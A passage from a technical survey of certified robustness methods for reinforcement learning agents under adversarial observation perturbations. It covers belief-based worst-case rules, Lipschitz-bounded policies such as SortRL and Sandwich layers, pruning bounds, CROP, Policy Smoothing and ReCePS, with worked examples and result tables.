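At each step, CARRL uses only the latest observation and considers all states within ε of it. The belief-based method of Sun and Zheng also uses earlier observations to narrow this set. Suppose an agent on a line observes its position as 5.0 with ε = 0.5, so it must be between 4.5 and 5.5. After it moves 0.5 to the right, it must be between 5.0 and 6.0. If it then observes its position as 5.2, it must also be between 4.7 and 5.7, which narrows the range to between 5.0 and 5.7.

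A smaller set can justify a riskier action. In the earlier example, if past observations rule out every state where action 1 is worth less than 6, the rule takes action 1 instead of action 2. But if an attacker always shifts the position by the same amount, the agent can't rule out any states. In the example, the next observation would be 5.5, and the set would keep its full width.

Sun and Zheng also train the Q-network for use with the worst-case rule. They attack the observations during training and have the agent choose its actions by this rule. The training targets use the same rule for the next step, so the Q-values reflect the caution that later attacks will require, unlike CARRL's, which are computed as if later observations were correct.

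The method was tested in a 10 × 10 maze where the agent sees only its own coordinates. It earns 200 for reaching gold, loses 50 for reaching a bomb and loses 1 per step. The table gives the clean return and the lowest return under three attacks, one of them a learned adversary.

| | Clean | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 157 | −11 | −53 |
| SA-DQN | 21 | −98 | −100 |
| WocaR-RL | −63 | −100 | −63 |
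| Belief-based method | 163 | 147 | 114 |

Each figure is an average of only ten episodes, and returns varied widely. SA-DQN and WocaR-RL may have done badly because they penalise choosing different actions at nearby positions, which a maze can require.

Under a gradient attack at ε = 0.5, the full method scored 176. The worst-case rule without past observations scored −71, while an ordinary DQN agent acting on a single guess of the true state scored 46. The worst-case rule alone was therefore harmful here, although the agent in that test had trained with beliefs and then had to act without them.

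For Atari, Sun and Zheng replace the history with a diffusion model, a network that removes noise from images. It produces four denoised versions of each screen, and the agent takes the action whose lowest value across the four is highest. On Pong with perturbations of 15/255, this agent scored at least 19.3 under all three attacks, while SA-DQN scored −20 or less. But the agent processed 6.6 frames per second, compared with 502 for SA-DQN. A faster diffusion model reached 93 frames per second and scored at least 18.2.

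Neither version gives a certificate, because the true state may not be among the 30 guesses in the maze or the four cleaned-up screens in Pong. Sun and Zheng also leave open how well the method would resist an attacker who manipulates the agent's beliefs.

A theorem bounds the loss for an exact version without beliefs, but the bound is far too loose to use. Suppose γ = 0.99, rewards lie between 0 and 1, the transition probabilities are the same in every state, and moving a state by ε changes the reward by at most 0.01. The theorem then allows a loss of about 394, although no return can exceed 100.

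Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham argue in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) that worst-case rules give up too much reward when nobody is attacking. They propose weighting the possible states by their probability. If action 1 is worth 8 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1, its average is 7.4, so the agent would prefer it to an action that is always worth 6. This recovers reward when the probabilities are right, but an attacker may be able to exploit the unlikely state.

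### When the bounds are too loose

CARRL chooses an action by ranking the lower bounds, and loose bounds can change that ranking. In the toy network at ε = 0.3, the true minimum is 0.75 for a1 and 0.5 for a2, so a1 is the safer choice. Interval bound propagation gives lower bounds of 0.2 and 0.5, so the rule would choose a2. The convex relaxation that CARRL uses gives 0.62 and 0.5, so the rule chooses a1, even though the bound for a1 is still too low. Loose bounds don't change the choice if they are all too low by the same amount.

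In collision avoidance, Everett and colleagues compared their bounds with tighter ones that take much longer to compute. For ε below 0.1, both sets of bounds led to the same action more than 99% of the time. Adding CARRL to an already trained network works well in settings like this one, where the network has two layers of 64 units, only two inputs are uncertain, and ε is small.

An Atari network has 28,224 inputs, and the attacker may change all of them. The certification rate of ordinary Atari networks was 0 even at one brightness level, so the intervals of different actions overlapped at every step. CARRL could still pick the action with the highest lower bound, but that ranking might reflect how loose the bounds are more than how good the actions are. The designer therefore needs to train the network for tight bounds first, as SA-DQN and RADIAL do. CARRL could then run on that network,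 since it needs only the weights.

Such training helps only up to a certain budget. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025), the certification rate of RADIAL's Atari agents dropped to 0 at larger budgets. A designer can check for this problem by comparing CARRL's certificate with the range of possible returns. In collision avoidance, returns range from −0.25 to 1, so a certificate of 1.25 or more is uninformative.

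## Policies whose sensitivity is limited by design

The training methods described so far need separate bounds for each observation. A designer can instead build the policy network so that its outputs never change faster than a known rate. This limit holds for every observation, however the network was trained, and computing a certificate takes only one ordinary pass through the network.

### A certificate from one number

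A function has a Lipschitz constant of L if moving its input by a distance d never moves its output by more than L × d. Suppose the outputs are action scores and we measure distances in the ℓ∞ norm. An attacker with budget ε can lower the top score by at most Lε and raise any other by at most Lε. The attacker therefore can't change the top action if its margin, the lead over the second-highest score, exceeds 2Lε. The certified radius is the margin divided by 2L.

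In the toy network from the first section, Q(a1) changes by at most 4 per unit of x and Q(a2) by at most 1, so L = 4. At x = 0.5 the margin is 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7, which gives a certified radius of 0.7/8, or about 0.088. Interval bound propagation (IBP) certified about 0.117, and the true limit is 0.175. The Lipschitz certificate is weaker partly because L is set by the steepest part of the function, above x = 1, where Q(a1) changes by 4 per unit of x. Near x = 0.5, Q(a1) changes by 3 per unit.

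*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives the general rule for other norms. Under the ℓ2 norm, the margin only has to exceed √2·Lε, because L then limits the combined change in all the scores.

### Why multiplying layer norms is loose

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a large network is NP-hard. The usual shortcut is to multiply the layers' norms, where a layer's norm is the largest factor by which it can enlarge a change in its input. ReLU never enlarges a change, so only the weights affect the product.

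In the toy network, the hidden layer can double a change in x. The output layer can triple a change in the hidden units, but only if h1 and h2 move equally far in the same direction. The hidden layer can never produce such a change, because h2 moves at most half as fast as h1, and in the opposite direction. Multiplying the two factors therefore overestimates the network's sensitivity as 6 instead of 4, and the certified radius falls to 0.7/12, or about 0.058. A deep network can have such a mismatch between every pair of adjacent layers, and the resulting errors multiply.

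A designer can keep the product at 1 by limiting every layer's norm to 1. For the ℓ∞ norm, this means the absolute weights of each neuron can add up to at most 1, which is a severe restriction. If a network has to detect whether any of 100 pixels is lit, a neuron that weights all of them equally can give each a weight of at most 0.01, so one lit pixel changes its output by at most 0.01. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues proved that for tasks of this kind with d pixels, there are sets of black-and-white images on which no such network, however deep, can certify a radius above 1/(2d), or 0.005 for 100 pixels. The maximum of the pixels has the same Lipschitz constant but reaches a radius of 0.5, because a single lit pixel changes it by 1.

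### SortRL

Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, built a policy from neurons that can take such maximums. They call the method SortRL, after the SortNet architecture that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues had designed for image classifiers. Each neuron

1. adds a learned number to each of its inputs,
2. takes the absolute values,
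3. sorts them from largest to smallest,
4. adds them up with the fixed weights 1 − ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ² and so on, where ρ is a setting of at least 0 and less than 1.

With ρ = 0.5, the weights are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. If the absolute values are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1, the output is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.3375. An attacker who raises all three values by 0.1 raises the output by 0.0875. With ρ = 0, the neuron outputs the largest value.

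None of the four steps can increase the largest change among its inputs, so the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The certified radius is therefore half the margin, which is the top action's lead over the runner-up. To certify the top action against changes of up to one brightness level (1/255) per pixel, that lead must be at least about 0.008.

These networks are hard to train by ordinary reinforcement learning. Every neuron's output is zero or positive, and the outputs grow from layer to layer unless the program subtracts their average. That average shifts while an agent is learning, because the agent keeps reaching different states. Nie and colleagues therefore train an ordinary DQN or PPO agent first and record its choices, in 100,000 states for the video games. The SortRL network learns to imitate these choices, like the student networks of Fischer and colleagues.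 An additional loss widens the margin up to a chosen threshold, but only in states where the student already agrees with its teacher. Training first emphasizes imitation, then gradually shifts the emphasis to the margin.

The table gives the clean return, then the return under a ten-step gradient attack at 5/255. The certification rates are for 1/255.

| | Freeway | RoadRunner | Pong | BankHeist |
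|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | 30.0 / 27.7 | 45,870 / 3,350 | 21.0 / −19.8 | 1,238 / 1,130 |
| RADIAL | 33.2 / 29.1 | 44,495 / 23,820 | 21.0 / 21.0 | 1,350 / 1,183 |
| WocaR-RL | 31.2 / 21.1 | 44,156 / 3,490 | 21.0 / −20.7 | 1,220 / 1,094 |
| SortRL | 33.9 / 33.9 | 43,697 / 40,905 | 21.0 / 21.0 | 1,324 / 1,318 |
| Certification rate, SA-DQN | 1.0000 | 0.6020 | 1.0000 | 0.9763 |
| Certification rate, RADIAL | 0.9982 | 0.9942 | 0.8949 | 0.9817 |
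| Certification rate, WocaR-RL | 0.9990 | 0.9841 | 0.5905 | 0.9675 |
| Certification rate, SortRL | 0.9994 | 0.9998 | 1.0000 | 0.9969 |

SortRL's clean returns were about the same as those of its DQN teachers, and the attack reduced them by less than 7% in every game. On four simpler control tasks, it also resisted attacks better than its PPO teacher, though its clean returns were slightly lower on two of them, MountainCar and LunarLander. Nie and colleagues suggest that the margin loss makes the policy too smooth for these tasks.

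The attacked returns are probably too high. At 3/255, WocaR-RL scored 38,720 on RoadRunner under this attack, but only 8,239 under the strongest attack Liang and colleagues tried. Nie and colleagues also used the stronger attacks of Wu and Vorobeychik. On Freeway at 20/255, SortRL scored 27.2, compared with 21.2 for the best earlier method.

The Lipschitz limit holds in every state, but training widened the margin only in states that the teacher had visited without an attack. If an attacker leads the agent to other states, the margins there may be too small for a certificate. SortRL also requires a finite set of actions.

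### Pendulum and Pong with limited networks

Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, trained limited networks directly with PPO. They used the ℓ2 norm and compared several kinds of layer:

- Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its norm, so that no layer enlarges a change.
- Cayley layers use matrices that preserve the length of every vector, so they do not shrink changes either.
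- Sandwich layers limit the weights before and after the nonlinear function jointly.

In the simplest Sandwich layer, with one input and one unit, the two weights are √2·b and √2·a, where a² + b² = 1. With b = 0.8 and a = 0.6, the weights are 1.13 and 0.85. The first weight may enlarge a change in the input because the second shrinks it enough to keep their product, 0.96, below 1.

In the pendulum task, the agent swings a pendulum upright and balances it with a torque between −1 and 1. An unlimited network had a return of −153, and a Sandwich network with a limit of 4 had −157, where 0 would be perfect. Barbara and colleagues attacked both through a differentiable simulator, searching for the sequence of perturbations that lowered the reward most. An attack of size 0.11 stopped the unlimited policy from balancing the pendulum, while under the Sandwich policy the pendulum only wobbled. The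 limit of 4 means this attack can change the Sandwich network's output by at most 4 × 0.11 = 0.44. The Sandwich policy also kept working with a delay of 0.1 seconds, which made the unlimited policy fail.

The measure for Pong is the smallest attack that made the agent lose on average. Attack sizes are apparently in brightness levels out of 255. The "steepest found" column gives the fastest change a gradient search found, which is a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant.

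| Layers | Proved limit | Steepest found | Clean return | Losing attack, ℓ2 | Losing attack, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 738 | 20.1 | 19.5 | 0.38 |
| Spectral normalisation | 10 | 2.78 | −19.4 | – | – |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.3 | 0.49 |
| Cayley | 10 | 8.99 | 17.8 | 154 | 1.59 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 6.90 | 19.5 | over 200 | 2.08 |
| Sandwich | 100 | 42.5 | 20.2 | 43.3 | 0.63 |

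With a sensitivity limit of 10, the network with spectral normalisation reached little more than a quarter of that limit and never learned to win. Raising the limit to 100 let it win, but it was then hardly more robust than an ordinary network. The Sandwich network with a limit of 10 lost almost no clean return and withstood ℓ2 attacks more than ten times as large.

Loose bounds are only part of the explanation. At a limit of 100, the Sandwich network and the one with spectral normalisation were about equally steep, yet the Sandwich network had the higher clean return, and disrupting it took an ℓ2 attack twice as large. Cayley layers had a tighter bound than Sandwich layers at a limit of 10 but did slightly worse. Barbara and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of functions that Sandwich layers can represent. Spectral normalisation also greatly slowed training, so longer runs might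 narrow its gap with the Sandwich network.

They report no certification rates, and an ℓ2 limit gives only a weak guarantee against ℓ∞ attacks on images. Changing each of an Atari network's 28,224 inputs by one brightness level is a change of 168 levels in the ℓ2 norm. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a network with a limit of 10 needs a margin of about 9.3 between its top two scores to guarantee that its action stays the same. SortRL, whose limit is in the ℓ∞ norm, kept its perfect Pong score under attacks of five brightness levels, while the best Sandwich agent lost at about two. The agents and the attacks also differed in other ways.

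### Tasks that need abrupt actions

The best pendulum policy switches abruptly from full torque in one direction to full torque in the other at certain angles and speeds. A network whose sensitivity is limited to 4 cannot do this, because the observation must change by at least 0.5 for its output to go from −1 to 1. Barbara and colleagues argue that the abrupt switch is best only if the measurements are perfect. With a small error near the switch, the agent pushes the pendulum the wrong way at full torque. Smoothing the switch barely harmed the policy at a limit of 4, but noticeably harmed it at a limit of 3.

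The objection is weaker when the actions are discrete, because the action can change abruptly where two scores cross, even if the scores change slowly.

A single limit for the whole network may also be too strict in one region and too loose in another. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) warns that this can keep training from reaching the best policy. Separate limits for each region would avoid this, but nobody knows the right values in advance. The method L2C2 therefore replaces these limits with a penalty on steep changes near the states in the training data (*Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, 2026), so it no longer provides the guarantee.

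### Smoothness penalties

Shen, Li and colleagues (2020) proposed an early penalty of this kind, SR²L, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*. They argue that physical systems mostly change smoothly, so similar states usually call for similar actions. Training should then be faster if it searches only among smooth policies.

Shen and colleagues' penalty is nearly the same as the one in the search-based version of SA-PPO. It likewise guarantees nothing about the policy, because the search may miss the worst observation. On four simulated robots, the penalty raised the average return over ten training runs. It also made the return fall more slowly as random or adversarial errors in the observations grew.

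### Lipschitz policies on robots

Work on real robots mostly uses Lipschitz limits to stop vibration. A policy trained in simulation may learn to change its torques faster than real motors can follow. Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, tested such a limit on TOCABI, a 100 kg humanoid. With the ordinary policy, the robot vibrated and could not walk. With spectral normalisation and a factor of 0.2 on the last layer, it walked without visible vibration, but it followed commands less accurately than with a policy trained with a gradient penalty. When it walked straight ahead, its squared speed error was 0.032, compared with 0.016 for the gradient-penalty policy. In simulation, a factor of 0.1 prevented the policy from learning at all.

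In principle, this network also limits the effect of observation errors. An error of length 0.1 can change the average action by at most 0.02, in the network's own units. But Shin and colleagues estimated the layer norms by power iteration, which can slightly underestimate them, so a proof would require checking the final weights exactly. They did not test attacks on the observations.

*TACO* (2025) limits the norm of every layer in a policy for acrobatic drone flight and states the resulting product bound, but again to make actions smooth. Other recent humanoid policies rely on penalties. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (He and Nakamura, 2026) sets different limits for different directions so that the robot gives way when someone pushes it, but enforces them only by a penalty during training. *DAMP* (2026) penalises the average squared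 gradient over recorded states.

*Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) comes closer to a guarantee against observation errors. It trains a policy to copy recorded behaviour with a fixed limit on its Lipschitz constant, and relates that limit to the largest possible drop in performance. According to the paper, the bound is conservative, so a policy with a large constant may still be robust.

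### Pruning

Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, apply the product of layer norms to pruning, which means setting some of a network's weights to zero. They start from the total variation bound of Zhang, Chen and colleagues and replace the change in action probabilities with a Lipschitz limit:

loss of return under the optimal attack ≤ α × c × L̃ × ε

Here α is the constant from the original bound, c depends on the type of policy, and L̃ is a product of layer norms. The theorem covers policies that draw their action from a normal distribution with fixed spread, or that turn scores into probabilities with softmax. Pedley and colleagues chose norms that cannot increase when a weight is set to zero, so pruning a fixed network never raises the bound.

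The title claims more than this, because lowering an upper bound on the loss does not necessarily reduce the loss itself. In the toy network, Q(a1) = 2·h1 + h2. Removing the weight on h2 lowers L̃ from about 5.5 to 4.5. But h2 had been cancelling part of h1's effect, so near x = 0.5 the slope of Q(a1) rises from 3 to 4. a1's lead also shrinks from 0.7 to 0.2, and the perturbation needed to change the action falls from 0.175 to 0.04. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that a tighter bound, based on the network's slope at each state, may rise under pruning.

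The proof has other limits:

- It applies to fixed weights, and further training can raise the norms again.
- It assumes an ℓ2 budget, while the experiments use ℓ∞.
- Its α lacks the factor that Andam and colleagues later added, and c for softmax policies should be √2/4 instead of 1/4. Neither error affects the claim that pruning cannot raise the bound.

The bound is also very loose. With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, and the experiments' action spread of 0.1, the bound is useful at a budget of 0.075 only if L̃ is below about 0.017. A policy that insensitive would hardly react to its observations. A single random 256 × 256 matrix that preserves all lengths multiplies L̃ by more than 12.

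Pedley and colleagues gradually pruned PPO agents during training with the SA penalty, then measured their returns under four attacks. For each method, they picked the pruning level with the best average of clean and attacked return. The table gives the results relative to unpruned agents.

| | Weights removed | Clean return | Return under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, smallest weights | 30% | 1.00 | 1.63 |
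| Hopper, random weights | 90% | 1.00 | 1.51 |
| Walker2d, smallest weights | 70% | 1.33 | 1.09 |
| Walker2d, random weights | 30% | 1.29 | 1.43 |
| HalfCheetah, smallest weights | 90% | 1.02 | 1.24 |
| HalfCheetah, random weights | 85% | 0.90 | 1.62 |

Moderate pruning often helped, but choosing the best level after seeing the scores exaggerates the gain. The best levels also spanned a wider range than the 30–70% that the paper emphasises. With two other ways of choosing which weights to prune, Walker2d agents earned 0.81 and 0.94 times the return of unpruned agents under the worst attack.

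## CROP and the step from single actions to whole episodes

If every action in a deterministic episode has a certificate, an attacker cannot lower the return, but a single uncertified step can lead to states that nobody has checked. Most agents have a few such steps. For example, SA-DQN's certification rate of 0.984 on BankHeist leaves 16 of every 1,000 steps uncertified. With two possible actions at each of those 16 steps, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible episodes, and more if some actions in the newly reached states also lack certificates.

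### Searching every branch

Oikarinen and colleagues describe an exact search for the worst of these episodes. It needs a simulator that can return to a saved state, and it works as follows:

1. At the starting state, use the Q-value intervals to list every action that an attacker might induce, as in WocaR-RL.
2. Simulate each listed action and save the resulting state with the reward so far.
3. Do the same for every saved state until all branches have ended, and report the lowest total.

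In a deterministic environment, the result is a lower bound on the return under attack, because every possible attack follows one of the branches. Loose intervals can only lower the bound. But the number of branches grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

Oikarinen and colleagues therefore propose a shortcut, the greedy worst-case reward. It follows a single branch by always taking the listed action with the lowest Q-value, so computation grows only linearly with the number of steps.

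The return found by the greedy search is not a bound. Suppose the intervals allow two actions, which the network values at 5 and 4. The greedy search takes the one valued at 4. But Q-values estimate the return without later attacks, and the action valued at 5 may lead to a state where one more wrong action reduces the return to 0. The greedy search never explores that state, so its result can be too high. Its result can also be too low, if it follows a branch that exists only because the intervals are loose.

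Oikarinen and colleagues checked the shortcut by running both searches on the first 80 frames of Freeway and recording whether the agent still scored a point. The results agreed in every episode at three perturbation budgets. At two others, they agreed in 37 of 40 episodes, and the greedy figure was too high in the remaining three. The next table compares the greedy figure with other measures on full games, with a budget of one brightness level. A3C is another standard training algorithm, used here without robust training.

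| | Certification rate | Clean return | Return under gradient attack | Greedy worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist, SA-DQN | 0.976 | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,197 |
| Pong, A3C | 0.000 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −21.0 |
| Pong, RADIAL | 0.894 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| RoadRunner, SA-DQN | 0.602 | 45,870 | 44,300 | 0 |
| RoadRunner, RADIAL | 0.994 | 44,495 | 44,445 | 45,770 |

The certification rate is a poor guide to how much return a policy could lose. On Pong, RADIAL lacked certificates for a tenth of its actions, yet the greedy search did not lower its score. On RoadRunner, the same search reduced SA-DQN's return to zero, although the gradient attack had barely lowered it. An attacker may not be able to do the same, since the intervals may allow some actions that no real perturbation can cause.

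### Smoothing the Q-function

CROP, the framework of Wu and colleagues, replaces bound propagation with randomized smoothing. It uses only the network's outputs, so it does not matter how wide the network's intervals are. The program adds normal noise Δ with standard deviation σ to every input and averages the Q-values over the noise:

Q̃(s, a) = average of Q(s + Δ, a)

The agent takes the action with the highest average. Let q₁ and q₂ be the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled so that the lowest possible Q-value is 0 and the highest is 1. The certified radius in the ℓ2 norm is

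r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If q₁ = 0.7 and q₂ = 0.5, then Φ⁻¹(q₁) is 0.52 and Φ⁻¹(q₂) is 0, so the radius is about 0.26σ.

The formula follows from the rule for Lipschitz networks. For any network, averaging over the noise ensures that σΦ⁻¹(q) changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, so the certified radius is half the gap in σΦ⁻¹(q) between the two best actions.

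The radius scales with σ, but a larger σ also blurs the observation, which tends to bring q₁ and q₂ closer together. The best σ depends on the game and the agent. On Pong, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, it was between 0.01 and 0.03 for most agents, while on Freeway some agents kept their clean return even at σ = 4.

Nobody can compute the average exactly, so Wu and colleagues estimated it by running the network on 10,000 noisy copies of each observation. At 95% confidence, each rescaled average may be off by up to about 0.012. Allowing for this error cuts the radius in the example from 0.26σ to 0.23σ. If q₁ and q₂ differ by less than about 0.024, there is no certificate. The computation took two to nine seconds per step, which is far too slow to play an Atari game in real time.

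The certificate applies to the averaged policy, not to the original network. An agent that skips the averaging at run time has no guarantee.

On Pong, the certified radius is small while the ball flies towards the opponent, grows as the ball comes back towards the agent, and drops again once either side scores. The radius is therefore smallest when the agent's action hardly matters. Many of the steps without a certificate are probably harmless, which may be why RADIAL kept its perfect score with a certification rate of only 0.894.

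### A search tree ordered by budget

CROP uses these radii to search for the worst episode. At each state, it computes a separate radius for the second-best action, the third-best and so on. An attacker can induce an action only if the attack budget is at least that action's radius.

The search starts with the episode that the agent plays without an attack. It queues every action the agent did not take, sorted by radius. It then removes the action with the smallest radius, plays the episode from that action to the end, and adds the new alternatives to the queue.

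Suppose the original episode earns 3 points and the smallest radius along it is 0.02. The certified return is 3 for every budget below 0.02. At 0.02 a new branch becomes possible, and if it earns only 2 points, the certified return falls to 2. This gives a certified return for every budget, not just for one chosen in advance.

Wu and colleagues stop following a branch once it has earned as much as the worst branch found so far. This only works if rewards are never negative, so they scored a lost ball as 0 instead of −1. They say they made this change for Freeway, but they presumably mean Pong, since Freeway has no ball. The certified return on Pong therefore includes only the points the agent wins.

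Even with such shortcuts, some searches took four to five days. The searches covered 200 steps on Atari but only ten on CartPole and Highway, a simulated motorway with several cars. Each result holds for one starting state, in a game whose randomness the researchers had fixed.

Confidence is also a problem, because each radius holds with 95% confidence and the search relies on many of them. Wu and colleagues give the overall confidence as 0.95 to the power N, where N is the number of explored states in which someone can attack. They expect N to be small, but in their own setup the attacker may change every observation, so every explored state counts. Confidence is already below 50% with N = 14 and practically zero with N = 200. The error estimates are cautious, so the certificates are probably more reliable than this. A stricter standard would also need only a small change, since the allowance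 for error only has to grow from 0.012 to about 0.022 to give 95% confidence in 1,000 states at once.

### Which agents did best

Wu and colleagues applied CROP to agents trained by nine methods, but did not test every method in every environment. The table lists the agents with the strongest certificates.

| | Largest certified radii | Highest certified returns |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | RADIAL for σ up to 1, SA-DQN at σ = 4 | RADIAL |
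| Pong | SA-DQN with relaxation | SA-DQN |
| CartPole | CARRL at larger σ | CARRL, sometimes RADIAL |
| Highway | CARRL at small σ | CARRL at small σ, RADIAL at large σ |

On Freeway, agents had small radii at every σ, whether they were trained in the ordinary way, with random noise, or on attacked images. Smoothing therefore does not replace robust training. It helps most when the underlying network already tolerates noise.

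Freeway is a lenient test because always moving forward is a reasonable way to play it. SA-DQN reached radii above 2 there, while changing every pixel of an 84 × 84 image by one brightness level has an ℓ2 norm of only 0.33. But noise of σ = 4 almost completely hides an image whose pixels range from 0 to 1, so an agent that still plays well may be using little of what is on the screen.

To test how tight the certified returns were, Wu and colleagues attacked each agent from the same starting state with a ten-step gradient search. Over a wide range of budgets, the attacked return equalled the certified return from the tree search. The true worst-case return lies between the two, so it is known exactly when they are equal, even if the attack is weak in general.

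The agreement was good for SA-DQN on Freeway and for small budgets on CartPole. On Highway, a clear gap remained for RADIAL and CARRL at large σ. On Pong, the search guaranteed a positive score only for small σ and small budgets. Some agents had the same attacked return but very different certified returns.

### Smoothing the whole episode

A method that needs less computation adds noise to each observation only once and lets the agent act on the noisy version. It runs 10,000 such episodes without an attacker, records the returns, and calculates how far an attack could shift their distribution.

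This calculation uses the total Euclidean length of the attack, which is at most ε√H when the perturbation at each of H steps is at most ε. For example, a limit of 0.1 per step over 200 steps gives a total of at most 0.1 × √200 ≈ 1.41.

CROP uses this total, ε√H, to bound the median return under attack. The median is at least the p′-quantile of the returns without an attack, where p′ = Φ(−ε√H/σ). With σ = 1 and a total of 1.41, p′ is about 0.08, so the median under attack is at least the score that the agent beats in about 92% of its noisy episodes without an attack. If the total exceeds about 3.4σ, 10,000 episodes are too few to determine the quantile.

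CROP also has a bound on the mean return, but it is much looser. In the same example, it subtracts 1.13 times the range of possible returns, so it guarantees nothing. A slightly better proof would halve this amount, but the bound would still be weak.

Both proofs assume that the attacker fixes all perturbations in advance. A real attacker could watch the game and wait for the right moment. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, allow for this. Their attacker sees all earlier states, actions and noise, and may divide a total budget B over the steps in any way. If the noisy agent succeeds with probability p without an attack, then under any such attack it succeeds with probability at least

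Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

Success can mean winning a round or reaching a certain score. With p = 0.95 and σ = 1, a total budget of 1.41 lowers the guaranteed probability to 0.59. With B = ε√H, the formula gives the same bound on the median as CROP, so CROP's bound also holds against attackers who react to the game.

The proof has to allow for later perturbations that depend on earlier noise. Kumar and colleagues start at the end of the episode and move the budget backwards. At each stage, they show that combining the last two portions of the budget in one step lets an attacker do at least as much harm in the worst case. For normal noise, only the length of a perturbation matters, not its direction. In the end, the whole budget is applied to a single number in the first observation, and the proof only has to compare two normal distributions whose means are B apart.

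A total budget gives the attacker more freedom than a budget per step. A certificate for a total of 1.41 covers both 0.1 per step for 200 steps and a single perturbation of 1.41. A certificate for 0.1 per step covers total budgets only up to 0.1.

For images, the conversion requires a lot of noise. Changing every pixel by one brightness level takes a budget of 0.33 for one 84 × 84 frame and 3.3 for 100 frames. An agent that wins 95% of its rounds would need noise with σ = 2, twice the full range from black to white, to guarantee that it still wins 50% under the 100-frame change. In contrast, SA-DQN could certify every action on Pong against a change of one brightness level.

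### Where Policy Smoothing works

Kumar and colleagues trained agents with noise and certified them at 95% confidence on four tasks, using 10,000 episodes for each. The tasks were CartPole, 250 steps of Freeway, a single round of Pong, and Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. CROP's tree search cannot handle Mountain Car's continuous actions.

Kumar and colleagues compared the scores guaranteed by these certificates with the scores of ordinary agents under attack. To conserve its budget, the attack changes an observation only if the resulting action has a much lower Q-value than the best one. On CartPole and Pong, the ordinary agents scored less under this attack than the smoothed agents were guaranteed to score under any attack. The smoothed agents scored much higher than their guarantee under the attack, but Kumar and colleagues could not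 tell whether the bound was loose or the attack was weak.

For a full game of Pong, in which one side has to score 21 points, the certificate became useless. The formula is the best possible in general, because in some environments the first observation decides everything and an attacker can reach the bound exactly. In Pong, however, one round hardly affects the next. If an attacker perturbs the observations in a single round by a total of 0.5σ, and the agent would win that round with probability 0.95 without the attack, the guaranteed probability is still 0.87. Doing this in 25 rounds takes a total perturbation of 0.5σ × √25 = 2.5σ. If the agent would also win the full game with probability 0.95 without an attack, the guaranteed probability of winning it falls to 0.20, even though the guarantee for each round is still 0.87.

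CROP's tree search follows the actual game, so it can use this independence, but it is far too slow for a full game. Smoothing scales to long episodes, but its guarantee always assumes the worst-case environment.

### Reweighting the sampled returns

Kumar and colleagues bound the mean return by applying their formula to the probability of exceeding each possible score and adding up the results. *ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) bounds the mean directly. It treats an attack as a change in the probabilities of the sampled episodes, limited by total variation distance or a similar measure. It finds the allowed change that lowers the average return the most by solving a convex optimisation problem with only two unknowns, then runs a larger set of episodes to allow for sampling error.

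Suppose 90% of an agent's noisy episodes earn 10 and the rest earn 0, so the mean is 9. If the total budget equals σ, the total variation distance is at most 0.38. In the worst case, the attack reduces the return from 10 to 0 in 38% of all episodes, and the mean falls to 5.2.

For this example, Policy Smoothing guarantees 6.1, because total variation distance does not use all that is known about normal noise. ReCePS can use other measures that avoid this loss. Mu and colleagues report higher bounds under the ℓ2 norm than either earlier method gave. They argue that splitting the return into separate thresholds loses information. With enough thresholds and episodes, however, Policy Smoothing gives the best bound that the distribution of returns allows, so the improvement presumably comes from using a limited sample more efficiently.

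ReCePS also covers attacks that replace some of the agent's actions, and perturbations measured in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all inputs. With Gaussian noise, a separate ℓ1 certificate adds little, because a perturbation's ℓ2 norm never exceeds its ℓ1 norm, so an ℓ2 certificate also holds for the same radius in ℓ1. A later section discusses other researchers' extensions of smoothing to teams of agents.

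### Certificates for cautious users

A mean return can hide rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, adapt ReCePS to a measure that gives bad episodes more weight:

U = (1/β) × log(average of exp(β × return))

β is negative, and a more negative value means more caution. If an agent earns 10 or 0 with equal probability, the mean is 5, but U is only 2.8 at β = −0.2. An agent that always earns 5 has U = 5.

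Li and colleagues trained agents with different values of β, then certified them using both the ordinary mean and U. On the Lunar Lander task, the certified returns rose as β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell at −0.8. Moderately cautious agents had higher certificates even for the ordinary mean, especially at larger budgets.

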